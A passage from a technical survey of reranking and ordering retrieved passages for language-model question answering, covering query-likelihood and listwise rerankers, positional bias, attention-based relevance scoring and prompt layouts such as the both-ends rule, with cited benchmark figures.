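By Bayes' rule, scoring a passage by its probability given the question, the reverse of query likelihood, brings back log p(z), the log probability of the passage by itself. This term depends on whether the passage's prose is plain or unusual, whether its names are common or rare, and much else unrelated to the question.

In the invented example, the question's log-probability was 11.62 − 1.94 = 9.7 units higher after passage A than after passage B. If the model's probabilities obeyed Bayes' rule exactly, the reverse score would include the same 9.7 units of evidence, but averaged over a passage of 100 tokens, that is only about 0.1 per token. Two passages could easily differ by more than that because one has a more predictable style.

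Sachan and colleagues tested the reverse score on Natural Questions, where it ranked passages worse than the original retrievers did. Jiang and colleagues tried it inside their compression method, with 20 passages per question and a prompt cut to about half its length. Using it to help decide which passages to keep lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 77.2% to 56.0% when the relevant passage came first. The model scored 56.1% without any passages.

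### How accurately the scorers rank

For reordering, a scorer should be judged mainly by how often it puts a passage containing the answer in first place. Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues (2025) measured this for many rerankers on Natural Questions in *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?*, giving each one the same 100 BM25 passages per question.

| Scorer | Type | Answer in the top-ranked passage |
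|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | Retriever | 23.5% |
| FlashRank MiniLM | Small cross-encoder | 34.7% |
| T0-3B | Query likelihood | 35.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Listwise prompt | 41.6% |
| RankT5 3B | Trained pointwise reranker | 47.2% |
| LiT5-Distill XL v2 | Trained listwise reranker | 47.9% |

Training a model for ranking matters more here than whether it ranks pointwise or listwise. Sachan and colleagues found the same gap in 2022. Query likelihood ranked a passage containing an answer first for 36.1% of questions, compared with 44.2% for a monoT5 model of the same size. The gap was much smaller for the top 20 passages, which included an answer for 76.8% of questions with query likelihood and 78.7% with monoT5. Query likelihood is therefore better suited to choosing passages for the prompt than to choosing which passage should get the best position.

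A later method, *ASRank* (Abdallah, Mozafari and colleagues, 2025), scores the answer instead of the question. It has a language model describe the expected answer, then scores how well the answers drawn from each passage match that description. This ranked a passage containing an answer first for 47.3% of the Natural Questions set, compared with 35.4% for query likelihood.

Older datasets may overstate how well rerankers work, because the models could have seen the questions in training. Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues therefore collected 148 questions about material published after April 2025. The methods ranked in the same order as on the older datasets. RankZephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to rank lists, led with an nDCG@10 of 62.7. The largest monoT5 scored 60.8, compared with 52.2 for query likelihood with T0-3B and 46.4 for BM25.

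Reranking can also make a list worse. On Touché, a collection of arguments on debated questions, Sun and colleagues report scores of 44.2 for BM25, 38.6 for GPT-4, 32.4 for the largest monoT5 and 19.7 for query likelihood. Developers whose texts are unlike encyclopedia articles or web answers should test a scorer on their own questions before using it to reorder passages.

### Positional bias inside the ranker

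A listwise ranker takes a long prompt full of passages, as a generator does, so it can have a positional bias of its own. Sun and colleagues measured this effect in GPT-3.5-Turbo on 43 web search questions. When the model received BM25's results in their original order, its ranking scored 65.8, compared with 50.6 for BM25 alone. When they reversed the list first, its ranking scored 32.8, and when they shuffled it, 25.2, both far below BM25 alone.

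The sliding window doesn't explain this drop by itself. Each window passes its best ten passages upward, so a perfect ranker would bring the ten best passages to the top from any starting order. The model must have been judging the passages partly by their position.

Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, tried to remove this bias by training. They suspected that it comes from both the architecture of language models and the training data, where relevant passages are mostly near the top because a retriever put them there, so a model can learn to favour early passages. Their model, DebiasFirst, is a 7-billion-parameter listwise ranker with a remedy for each cause.

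The first remedy, positional calibration, begins by measuring the bias. Qiao and colleagues took 3,000 questions with 20 passages each, shuffled each list ten times, and had an existing ranker order all 30,000 lists. They counted how often passages moved from each input slot to each output rank. During training, they used inverse propensity scoring, which gives less weight to moves that the biased ranker made often and more weight to rare ones, such as a move from the last slot to the first rank.

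The other remedy reorders the training lists. A program shuffles the passages for each question, divides them into groups and rotates the groups, so that each passage appears in many parts of the list. The model then no longer learns that relevant passages come early.

To check the result, Qiao and colleagues tested the rankers by rotating a passage through 20 positions. DebiasFirst's performance barely changed, while the other rankers did worse when the passage came late. They also compared average nDCG@10 on ten datasets with passages in the order returned by the retriever Contriever and in shuffled order.

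| Listwise ranker | Retriever's order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| DebiasFirst | 52.4 | 52.0 |
| FIRST | 51.6 | 49.8 |
| RankZephyr | 51.1 | 49.8 |
| ListT5 | 49.1 | 48.8 |

When the input passages were shuffled, DebiasFirst lost 0.4 points, while FIRST, which has the same design without the remedies, lost 1.8. Much of the robustness comes from randomly shuffling the training lists, since a version trained without any such variation fell from 50.2 to 40.3. Either remedy alone scored within half a point of both together.

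DebiasFirst did worse than RankZephyr when the relevant passage was in one of the first three slots of the list, and worse than FIRST and ListT5 when it was in one of the first four. On MS MARCO, with passages in the retriever's order, it scored 43.7, compared with 44.3 for FIRST and 46.3 for ListT5. A retriever's order carries information about relevance, and a ranker biased toward early passages benefits somewhat from it. Removing the bias helps most when the retriever is often wrong or when passages from several sources arrive in no meaningful order.

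Another approach is to rank several shuffled copies of the list and combine the results, which multiplies the computation by the number of copies. Qiao and colleagues tried this with FIRST on two sets of web search questions. A single run of DebiasFirst beat FIRST's combined ranking on all 20 shuffles of one set and 17 of 20 shuffles of the other. They tested lists of 20 passages, and results may differ for longer lists.

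Pointwise scoring prevents passage order from affecting the scores, as long as each call contains a single passage. Ebrahimi and colleagues packed 20 passages into each request to Jev and asked a separate question about each one. This requires fewer calls, but the model can see the other passages, so the scores may depend on their order.

### Calls, time and money

The number of model calls depends on how many passages need scoring. A system that only reorders the passages already selected for the prompt might score 20, while one that also selects which passages to include might score 100.

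| Method | Calls for 20 passages | Calls for 100 passages | Can the calls run in parallel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 20 | 100 | Yes |
| Listwise, windows of 20 | 1 | About 10 | No, each window needs the previous result |
| Pairwise, all pairs | 190 | 4,950 | Yes |

With enough hardware, 100 pointwise calls can run in parallel and take little longer than one. Listwise windows overlap, so they have to run one after another. In 2023, Sun and colleagues measured 1.1 seconds per call for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 3.2 for GPT-4. Ranking 100 passages therefore took 11 seconds and cost 4 cents per question with GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared with 32 seconds and 60 cents with GPT-4. *Generate to Accelerate* (2026) proposes running the windows in parallel by having a language model write an artificial passage as a common reference point, so the windows no longer need to overlap.

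Ebrahimi and colleagues' 2026 comparison shows how the choice affects ranking quality, time and price. The table gives average nDCG@10 on their three web search datasets and on six from BRIGHT, a benchmark that requires reasoning to find the right passage. For instance, the passage needed to answer a question about a program's failure may share no words with the question. The times are medians for reranking 100 passages, and the prices are for 1,000 questions.

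| Reranker | Web search | BRIGHT | Seconds per question | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | 42.5 | 16.5 | 0.08 | – |
| MiniLM, small cross-encoder | 60.3 | 12.5 | 0.13 | Local |
| monoT5 3B, trained pointwise | 60.4 | 13.3 | 4.56 | Local |
| Qwen3-Reranker 0.6B, trained pointwise | 56.4 | 18.4 | 1.88 | Local |
| RankZephyr 7B, trained listwise | 60.8 | 19.6 | 21.65 | Local |
| Jev, graded scale | 58.8 | 23.2 | 0.74 | $2.10 |
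| GPT-4o-mini, graded scale | 60.1 | 29.4 | 16.87 | $10.44 |
| GPT-4o-mini, choosing from all 100 | 44.1 | 17.2 | 1.61 | $5.37 |

On ordinary web questions, the small cross-encoder ranks passages as well as rerankers that take more than 100 times as long. On BRIGHT, it does worse than BM25, and a general-purpose model with a graded prompt does far better. The times are only roughly comparable, because the local models ran on one graphics processor and the commercial models ran over a network.

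The last row shows results for an extreme form of listwise ranking, in which the model gets all 100 passages at once and picks the most relevant one. Ebrahimi and colleagues take its failure as a sign that listwise prompts fail on long inputs. RankZephyr, which ranks lists in windows of 20, had the best web search average in the table, so the length of the list seems to be the problem. When the researchers had Jev choose within smaller groups and then among the winners, its score on one web search dataset rose from 55.1 to 62.3. Jev was also biased towards the first option when choosing from the full list.

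### Do reasoning rerankers do better?

Since 2025, several rerankers have generated a chain of reasoning before judging a passage or ranking a list. In *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the reasoning itself helps. They trained pairs of pointwise rerankers, with both rerankers in a pair built from the same Qwen2.5 model and trained on the same roughly 386,000 examples. One learned to reason before answering "true" or "false", and the other learned to answer directly.

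The 7-billion-parameter direct reranker scored 62.4 on web search and 31.0 on BRIGHT, while the reasoning one scored 57.4 and 27.8. When the researchers made the reasoning reranker skip its reasoning, its BRIGHT score rose to 30.8. The likely cause is that once the model's reasoning has concluded that a passage is relevant, it gives nearly all the probability to "true". Almost none of the reasoning reranker's scores fell between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with 11% of the direct reranker's. A yes/no score is only useful for ranking if it preserves degrees of relevance, so a system that uses relevance prompting should read the probability of "Yes" before any reasoning.

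This result may not carry over to listwise rankers, which can use their reasoning to compare passages. *ReasonRank* (2025) describes one that reasons about the whole list before ordering it. *Think Thrice Before Reranking* (2026) reports a BRIGHT score of 35.7 for its 7-billion-parameter version, compared with 26.4 for a model of the same size that reasons without training for the task. A method that uses four separate chains of reasoning, each from a set perspective, reached 34.1 without such training. The comparison doesn't include a model trained to rank without reasoning, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from training alone.

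Reasoning is also slow. According to *Tool-Adaptive LLM Reranker* (2026), Rank-R1, a reasoning reranker with 14 billion parameters, handles about 30 questions an hour, while rerankers that score directly handle 500 to 1,000. Rank-R1 therefore takes about two minutes per question, which is too long for most question-answering systems.

Recent evidence favours models trained to rank without writing out their reasoning. *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026) presents a 3-billion-parameter reranker trained on ReasonRank's data without the reasoning chains. On average, it beat the 32-billion-parameter version of ReasonRank on BRIGHT. Only GroupRank, which reasons several times and combines the results, scored higher in that comparison. The small model computes relevance scores from its attention to the passages, and *Re$^3$Rank* (2026) likewise describes listwise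 rerankers that use attention this way as achieving state-of-the-art results.

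## Scoring passages by the generator's own attention

Relevance prompting and query likelihood need extra model calls to produce scores. But the generator already gives every passage some attention weight when it processes the prompt, and a program with access to the model's internals can use those weights as relevance scores. The model doesn't have to write out a ranking, so there are no faulty replies to repair.

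### Attention sorting

Peysakhovich and Lerer proposed the simplest version, attention sorting, in 2023:

1. Write the prompt with the passages in any order and the question at the end.
2. Run the generator until it produces the first token of its answer.
3. Record how much attention each passage token received in that step, in every layer and every attention head. A head is one of several attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel.
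4. Average the weights over layers, heads and the tokens of each passage, which gives one number per passage.
5. Sort the passages so that the one with the most attention comes last.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 if needed, then let the generator write its full answer.

The most attended passage goes last because the open models tested relied most on text near the end of the prompt. The method can work because a relevant passage drew much more attention, on average, than a distractor in the same position, even when the model failed to use the relevant passage in its answer.

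One sort is often not enough, because a distractor near the end can draw more attention than a relevant passage near the start simply due to its position. Suppose each slot draws one unit more attention than the slot before it, and the relevant passage draws 5.5 units more than a distractor would in its place. If the relevant passage starts in slot 3 of 20, it draws more attention than the distractors in slots 4 to 8 but less than the later ones, so the first sort moves it to slot 8. Further sorts move it to slots 13, 18 and finally 20.

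The process can also stall. If the last slot drew 10 more units of attention than the one before it, the relevant passage would stop at slot 19, no matter how many times the program sorted the list.

To test the method, Peysakhovich and Lerer built SynthWiki, a set of 990 questions about invented people, so no model could answer them from memory. GPT-4 wrote a one-paragraph biography of each person containing the answers to two simple questions, such as where the person was born or what their pet was called. Each prompt contained one relevant biography, shuffled among randomly chosen biographies of other people. Prompts of 1,000, 16,000 and 30,000 tokens held an average of about 5.5, 95 and 180 biographies.

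All the models lost accuracy as the prompts grew. Attention sorting recovered much of the loss in the open models, which were all based on Llama 2. A version that the company Together had trained on long-context question answering gained little from sorting more than twice, and with sorting it matched Claude 2, one of the best commercial models in the test. Two versions without that training had a stronger bias towards text near the end of the prompt. They kept improving up to the fifth sort, and their accuracy at 30,000 tokens more than doubled.

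SynthWiki is a favourable test because its distractors are random biographies of other people, which have little to do with a question that names a person. Search results usually resemble the question, and Peysakhovich and Lerer warned that distractors like these might also attract attention. Sorting would then move them into the best positions.

### Separating relevance from position

The raw attention a passage receives depends on both its relevance and its position. In a footnote, Peysakhovich and Lerer suggested estimating each position's bias and correcting for it, which would make repeated sorting unnecessary. Hsieh and colleagues developed such a correction the following year.

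They first gave Vicuna 7B, an open model, Natural Questions prompts with 20 passages and examined the questions it got wrong when the relevant passage was in slot 10. Average attention followed a U-shaped curve, with high values for the first and last passages, even after the passages were shuffled. In 74% of these cases, the passage most similar to the model's reply was in the half of the list that received more attention. Raw attention therefore indicates fairly well which passage the model will use, but it doesn't reliably identify the relevant one.

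Hsieh and colleagues assumed that the attention to passage d in slot k is a sum:

attention(d, k) = relevance(d) + bias(k) + noise.

A program can measure only the left side. To isolate the relevance, it puts a dummy passage, the same fixed text each time, in slot k and measures the attention again:

attention(dummy, k) = relevance(dummy) + bias(k) + noise.

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the slot's bias:

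attention(d, k) − attention(dummy, k) = relevance(d) − relevance(dummy) + noise.

The dummy's relevance is the same in every slot, so subtracting it lowers all the scores equally and can't change the ranking. Hsieh and colleagues call the difference calibrated attention. Its noise combines the errors of both measurements.

Here is an example with three passages for the question about the first Nobel Prize in Physics. The numbers are invented, there is no noise, and the dummy has a relevance of 0.5.

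| Slot | Passage | Relevance | Slot bias | Raw attention | Dummy's attention | Calibrated attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maria Goeppert Mayer | 2 | 7 | 9 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | List of Nobel laureates in Physics | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | Scientist | 1 | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 0.5 |

Raw attention ranks the article on Goeppert Mayer first and the list of laureates, which contains the answer, last. Calibrated attention ranks the list first.

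Attention sorting would also succeed here, but only on the second sort. The list receives the least attention, so the first sort moves it to slot 1 and puts the article on Goeppert Mayer last. In slot 1, the list's attention rises to 12, so the second sort moves the list to the end.

Hsieh and colleagues tested their assumptions on 100 questions with 20 passages each. If slot bias affects all passages alike, and one passage gets more attention in slot A than in slot B, another passage should too. This held in 83% of comparisons. If relevance affects attention in every slot, a passage that gets more attention than another in one slot should also get more in a different slot. This held in 72%. Chance would give about 50% in both tests.

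Adding relevance and bias also implies that the gap in attention between two passages should be the same in every slot. The gaps measured in different slots had a rank correlation of 0.76, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. A version that multiplies relevance and bias reached 0.75, so these data don't favour either form.

The 72% figure is more worrying for ranking, because in the other 28% of comparisons the slot determined which of two passages drew more attention, and subtracting a fixed amount per slot can't correct that. But in a list of 20, 171 of the 190 pairs are two distractors, so many of these reversals probably did no harm.

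When the relevant passage was in the middle of 20 passages, raw attention ranked it in the top three for 21% of questions, not far above the 15% expected by chance. Calibrated attention did so for 68%.

### Subtracting the attention for an empty question

Hsieh and colleagues' calibration requires an extra run of the model for each slot. *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers* (Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su, 2024) introduces in-context re-ranking (ICR), which avoids the per-slot runs by leaving the passages in place and replacing the question. ICR also uses the attention from every token of the question, not just from the last position in the prompt.

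The prompt contains an instruction, then the passages, then the question. For each passage token, the program adds up the attention it receives from the question's tokens over all layers and heads, and divides by the number of question tokens. It then repeats the measurement with "N/A" as the question and subtracts the second score from the first. It discards tokens with abnormally negative scores and adds up the remaining scores in each passage to get the passage's score.

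Each passage is in the same slot in both runs, so the subtraction removes the slot's bias. It also removes any attention the passage would draw regardless of the question, which in Llama 3.1 8B included attention to titles, names and punctuation. Because the question comes after the passages, the second run can reuse the stored computations for them, and calibration adds only about 30% overhead.

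Chen and colleagues removed the two main parts of the method in turn, using Llama 3.1 8B to rerank 100 BM25 passages. The scores are average nDCG@10 on SciFact (scientific claims) and FiQA (financial questions).

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 57.1 |
| Without subtracting the "N/A" attention | 50.0 |
| With attention from the last token only | 46.3 |
| With neither part | 40.5 |

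The version with neither part is equivalent to the scoring step of attention sorting. BM25's ranking averages 45.8 on these datasets, so one round of reordering by raw attention made the ranking worse.

Over 11 datasets, ICR with Llama 3.1 8B averaged 49.1, compared with 48.6 for RankGPT with the same model and 40.1 for BM25. With Mistral 7B, ICR's lead over RankGPT was larger, at 46.6 to 40.1, largely because Mistral returned a correctly formatted ranking only 34% of the time. ICR did especially well on FEVER, a set of claims to verify against Wikipedia, where it beat RankGPT by 26 points on claims that the relevant passage contradicts and by 9 points on claims that the passage supports.

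Some positional bias remains after the subtraction. On questions about Covid research, ICR scored 66.8 with the passages in BM25's order, 72.8 with the order reversed and 69.8 on average when Chen and colleagues shuffled them. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, the order changed recall by just over a point.

The scores also tend to be too high for passages that repeat the question's words. For the request "Give me all launch pads operated by NASA", ICR ranked a general definition of a launch pad first and a relevant article about a NASA launch complex 16th. Chen and colleagues warn that content providers could insert phrases into their texts to exploit this weakness.

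### Choosing the heads that track relevance

ICR adds up attention from all the heads, although many of them have little to do with finding relevant text. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) keep only 16 of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads. They take a small set of questions with known relevant passages, measure how much attention each head sends from the question to the relevant passage, and keep the heads with the highest averages. They also subtract the "N/A" attention, as ICR does.

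Selecting attention heads takes little data. Zhang and colleagues used 128 questions from Natural Questions to choose the heads for reranking on BEIR, a collection of search tasks from many fields. Three separate samples of 128 questions produced largely the same heads, and BEIR scores differed by at most 0.3 points.

Zhang and colleagues shuffled the passages and compared four sets of attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B to see whether the choice of heads matters. Sixteen random heads scored 37.5 on BEIR, and all the heads together scored 42.8. Heads that earlier research had identified as copying text from the prompt into the answer scored 43.4. The heads that Zhang and colleagues selected scored 47.5.

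Llama's selected heads scored 49.7 with the passages in BM25's order, so shuffling lowered the score by about 2 points. With Qwen 2.5 7B, shuffling lowered the same method's score from 44.2 to 31.9, well below BM25's 38.4. Choosing heads and subtracting the "N/A" attention therefore doesn't guarantee scores free of positional bias, and a team should test its own scoring model with shuffled lists.

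Selecting attention heads mattered more in the larger model. When Zhang and colleagues moved from the 8-billion to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, ICR's score fell from 48.5 to 47.1, while the score with selected heads rose slightly, from 49.7 to 50.1. RankGPT with the 70-billion-parameter model scored higher, at 51.9, but it needed more than 200 generation calls per question.

A head can send a lot of attention to the relevant passage and nearly as much to the distractors. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, therefore select heads by the contrast between the two. The score of head h on one question is

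S(h) = exp(s<sup>+</sup>/t) / (exp(s<sup>+</sup>/t) + Σ exp(s<sub>i</sub>/t)),

where s<sup>+</sup> is the head's attention to the relevant passage, s<sub>i</sub> is its attention to distractor i, and a smaller t makes the score more sensitive to differences. Suppose that one head gives the relevant passage 0.30 and a single distractor 0.29, while another gives them 0.10 and 0.01. Zhang and colleagues' criterion prefers the head with 0.30. With t = 0.1, the contrastive score is 0.52 for that head and 0.71 for the other, which separates the passages better.

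Tran and colleagues averaged this score over 1,000 questions, each with one relevant passage and 49 distractors that a retriever had ranked highly. They kept eight heads per model. The table shows average nDCG@10 on BEIR after reranking the top 40 passages from an embedding retriever, which scored 49.1 without reranking.

| Model | All heads (ICR) | Eight heads with the most attention to the relevant passage | Eight heads with the best contrast |
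|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.9 | 48.9 | 50.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2 | 51.3 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 49.2 | 48.6 | 52.4 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 49.1 | 50.0 | 51.0 |

Contrastive selection gave the best average for all four models, but it improved on the retriever by only 1.8 to 3.3 points. Using all the heads brought almost no improvement. Chen and colleagues reported large gains from reranking BM25's results, which left much more room for improvement.

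The averages also include losses on some datasets. On Quora, where the task is to find duplicate questions, every attention method scored below the retriever's 86.7, and one scored only 61.0. Tran and colleagues used the same instruction for all datasets, and they report that task-specific instructions can raise their method's score above the retriever's in such cases.

Passage length is another source of error, since a passage's score is a sum over its tokens. Chen and colleagues expected no length bias, because the weights from each question token add up to 1. Tran and colleagues found a strong bias toward longer passages when they tested more than 4,000 cases in which the relevant passage was at most a fifth as long as the longest distractor. When they used all the heads of Llama 3.1 8B without subtraction, the relevant passage outscored that distractor in only 31% of cases. Subtracting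 the "N/A" attention raised this to 59%, and also limiting the score to the contrastive heads raised it to 69%.

### Training the heads

Researchers have since trained the selected heads to rank passages. Training changes the model's weights, so the result is a separate reranker whose attention may differ from the generator's.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *HeadRank* that untrained heads give nearly identical scores to passages in the middle of a long list. Using only 211 questions, they trained the model on pairs of passages with adjacent relevance grades, such as 3 and 2, and rewarded it for spreading out the scores of the middle passages. On 11 datasets with 40 BM25 passages per question, a trained Qwen3 4B averaged 46.7, compared with 44.3 for contrastive heads without training and 44.9 for RankGPT. A model too small to write a good ranking can still produce useful attention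 scores. The 0.6-billion-parameter version reached 44.6, while RankGPT with the same small model scored 38.0, less than BM25's 38.8.

*Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* presents a reranker that uses 16 attention heads of Qwen3 4B to score 50 passages at once. On average over four datasets, it placed 63.6% of the relevant passages in the top five, compared with 58.1% for the same type of heads without training and 59.4% for a pointwise Qwen reranker with 4 billion parameters trained on the same data. The advantage over the pointwise reranker could come from reading the scores from attention or from processing all the passages together, since the two rerankers differ in both respects.

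The question may give little indication of what the relevant passage contains, especially when the answer depends on linking several facts. *Re³Rank* (Yan, Murawaki and colleagues, 2026) has one model write out its reasoning about the question and passages. A second model then processes the same prompt with the reasoning added, and two of its attention heads score each passage by the attention it gets from the reasoning instead of from the question.

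With Qwen3 4B and no training, taking attention from the reasoning instead of the question raised average nDCG@10 on nine datasets from 76.1 to 77.5. With training, the scores were 80.3 using the question and 82.2 using the reasoning, so training contributed more than reasoning. Jedidi and colleagues had found that reasoning made yes/no rerankers worse because it pushed their scores towards 0 or 1. Attention still yields graded scores after the reasoning, which may be why reasoning helps here.

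The reasoning takes time: Yan and colleagues measured 0.81 seconds per question for their 4-billion-parameter version, compared with 0.28 for the reranker of the same size that uses attention from the question. Their 0.6-billion-parameter version took 0.26 seconds and still ranked passages better than that larger reranker. They timed 50 questions run as a batch, so a single question could take longer.

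### Access, computing time and memory

All of these methods need the attention weights, which the interfaces of closed commercial models generally don't provide. A team with a closed generator can take the scores from an open model instead, and a small one may be enough. In tests on long chat histories, Zhang and colleagues found that scores from the selected heads of a 3-billion-parameter Llama put 86% of the relevant messages in the top ten, compared with 88% for the 70-billion-parameter model. However, the open model may distribute its attention differently from the generator.

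The methods also differ in how many times the model must process the passages before it can answer:

| Method | Runs needed to score K passages |
|---|---|
| Attention sorting | One for each sort |
| Calibrated attention with a dummy passage | One, plus about K for the dummy |
| ICR | One, plus about 30% for the "N/A" question |
| Selected heads with "N/A" subtraction | As for ICR, but the runs can stop at the deepest selected layer |

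After scoring, the generator has to process the passages again in their new order. Under a causal mask, the stored computations for each passage depend on everything before it, so the program can't just rearrange them. With 20 passages, calibrated attention takes about 22 runs in total. Measuring the slot bias once and reusing it would avoid most of these, but Peysakhovich and Lerer doubted that one correction would suit different tasks, or even different questions within a task.

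Fast attention software also makes attention weights harder to obtain. Each attention head in a layer produces a table of weights with one row and one column for every token in the prompt. For a prompt of 20,000 tokens and a layer with 32 heads, these tables would take up about 26 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. FlashAttention, a widely used method, saves this memory by computing attention in small blocks without storing the full tables, so a scoring program can't read the weights from them.

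In 2024, Chen and colleagues couldn't use vLLM, a popular program for running models quickly, because it had no interface for retrieving attention weights. They used a slower library, but ICR still took less than half as long as RankGPT running on vLLM. In that speed test, they had to cut passages to 100 words to fit in the graphics processor's memory.

A scoring program needs only the attention rows for the question's tokens, which it can compute separately. For a question of 20 tokens after 20,000 tokens of passages, all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B would produce about 820 megabytes of weights, while eight selected heads would produce about 6 megabytes. Selecting heads avoids most of this memory use, but someone still has to write code to extract the rows.

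Using only the most useful heads also saves computing time, because they are mostly in the middle layers and the later layers can be skipped. Peysakhovich and Lerer noticed in 2023 that attention differs most between relevant passages and distractors in the middle layers. When Tran and colleagues removed the second half of the layers from Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the rankings were almost as good, while memory use fell by about 40% and scoring time by about 20%. The shortened model can't write answers, so the system still needs the complete generator.

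## Placing the ranked passages in the prompt

Once a scorer has ranked the passages, a program still has to assign them to slots. Developers mostly choose among four layouts:

- best first, with rank 1 in slot 1, rank 2 in slot 2 and so on, which is how retrievers and rerankers already return their lists
- best last, the same list reversed, with the top passage usually next to the question
- both ends, with the highest ranks at the start and end of the list and the lowest in the middle
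- a fitted order, which gives the top passage the slot where the generator did best in its rotation test, the second passage the next best slot, and so on

Jiang and colleagues put the most relevant passages first because GPT-3.5-Turbo is biased toward the start of the prompt. Without reordering, their full compression method scored between 70.5% and 77.2%, depending on where the relevant passage was in the original list. With the passages sorted by query likelihood, it scored 76.2% regardless of the relevant passage's original position.

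### The both-ends rule and the tools that apply it

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, give the both-ends layout as a formula. In a prompt of k passages, the passage with rank i goes to

- slot (i + 1)/2 if i is odd
- slot k + 1 − i/2 if i is even.

With six passages, the odd ranks fill the prompt from the start and the even ranks fill it from the end, so ranks 1, 3, 5, 6, 4, 2 appear in that order. With 40 passages, the top 20 fill the first ten and last ten slots.

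Several software libraries for building RAG systems include this layout. LangChain's LongContextReorder class, now in its community package, takes the passages from lowest-ranked to highest and adds them alternately to the front and back of a new list. The top passage is added last, so whether it ends up first or last in the list depends on whether the number of passages is odd or even. Five passages come out as 1, 3, 5, 4, 2, which matches Jin and colleagues' formula. Six come out as 2, 4, 6, 5, 3, 1, the reverse of the formula's order. The ten-passage example in LangChain's *How to reorder retrieved results* also puts the top passage last and the second one first.

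This quirk matters if the generator has a clear bias toward one end. It matters most in a system that drops passages below a score threshold, because the number of passages then varies and the top passage switches ends from one question to the next. Writing the formula directly takes only a few lines of code and avoids the problem.

LangChain's class and Haystack's *LostInTheMiddleRanker* don't measure relevance, so neither corrects a badly ranked list. Haystack's ranker takes no question as input and relies on the list already being sorted. LlamaIndex's version first sorts the passages by score and then alternates them between the two ends, so a reranker placed before it has to update the scores as well as the order.

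AutoRAG, a program that searches for the best combination of RAG components, has an option called "long context reorder" that keeps the passages best first instead of reordering them, and adds a second copy of the top passage at the end. In *AutoRAG*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested this option on 107 questions about AI research papers, with five passages per prompt and GPT-3.5-Turbo as the generator. A GPT-4 judge gave the answers an average of 3.79 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for plain best first. Plain best first also did slightly better on two measures of word overlap and slightly worse on one of similarity in meaning. The gap in the judge's scores is close to the variation between runs, since a second run of the winning pipeline scored 3.80. With only five passages, the prompts also had hardly any middle where the top passage could be overlooked.

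### The order with the highest expected accuracy

If exactly one passage is relevant, the rotation curve determines the best layout. With a<sub>j</sub> again as the accuracy for slot j, let p<sub>i</sub> be the probability that the passage with rank i is the relevant one and s(i) the slot it goes to. The expected accuracy is

Σ p<sub>i</sub> × a<sub>s(i)</sub>,

summed over all ranks. It is highest when the likeliest passage gets the best slot, the next likeliest gets the next best, and so on. To see why, suppose that passage A is likelier to be relevant than passage B but has a worse slot. Swapping them changes the expected accuracy by the difference between their probabilities times the difference between the accuracies of their slots. Both differences are positive, so the swap helps. Any other order contains such a pair and can be improved in this way.

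Take the five-slot curve of Qwen 2.5 7B from the rotation test, and suppose the passages ranked 1 to 5 have probabilities of 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 of being the relevant one. In the retriever's order, the expected accuracy is

0.50 × 80.80 + 0.20 × 79.00 + 0.15 × 79.20 + 0.10 × 79.93 + 0.05 × 82.73 = 80.2%.

From best to worst, the slots are 5, 1, 4, 3 and 2, as Cuconasu and colleagues also list them. The fitted order puts rank 1 in slot 5, rank 2 in slot 1, rank 3 in slot 4, rank 4 in slot 3 and rank 5 in slot 2, which gives

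0.50 × 82.73 + 0.20 × 80.80 + 0.15 × 79.93 + 0.10 × 79.20 + 0.05 × 79.00 = 81.4%.

The table compares the layouts using the same probabilities. For contrast, its last column uses a much steeper curve, taken from GPT-3.5-Turbo's 2023 accuracies in slots 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 of a longer prompt and applied to the five slots of a short one.

| Layout | Ranks from first slot to last | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
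|---|---|---|---|
| Best first (retriever's order) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 80.2% | 66.1% |
| Random shuffle | – | 80.3% | 61.1% |
| Best last | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 81.2% | 60.3% |
| Both ends, top passage first | 1, 3, 5, 4, 2 | 80.7% | 67.4% |
| Both ends, top passage last | 2, 4, 5, 3, 1 | 81.4% | 63.5% |
| Order fitted to Qwen 2.5 7B | 2, 5, 4, 3, 1 | 81.4% | 63.3% |

For Qwen, the retriever's order does no better than a shuffle, because it puts the second and third passages in the two worst slots and the lowest-ranked passage in the best one. The fitted order gains 1.2 points over the retriever's order, and about 1 point of that comes from moving the top passage from slot 1 to slot 5. The exact order in the middle hardly matters. Placing the highest-ranked passages at both ends, with the top one last, comes within 0.01 points of the fitted order, so it isn't necessary to measure every slot precisely.

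Putting the top passage at the wrong end lowers the score more. The order fitted to the GPT-3.5-Turbo curve places the highest-ranked passages at both ends, with the top passage first. On the same curve, the order fitted to Qwen scores 4 points lower, and putting the best passage last does worse than shuffling. A team that changes its generator should therefore repeat the rotation test before keeping the old layout.

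The scorer only has to get the order of the probabilities right, because the best layout is the same whether the top passage has a probability of 0.50 or 0.90. The best layout also stays the same if the retriever sometimes returns no relevant passage, although reordering then helps less.

The calculation also assumes that distractors do the same harm in every position. The Qwen curve comes from prompts with weak distractors, but a high-ranking passage that misleads the generator would do more damage in a position where a relevant passage would help more.

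### Fitting the order to attention

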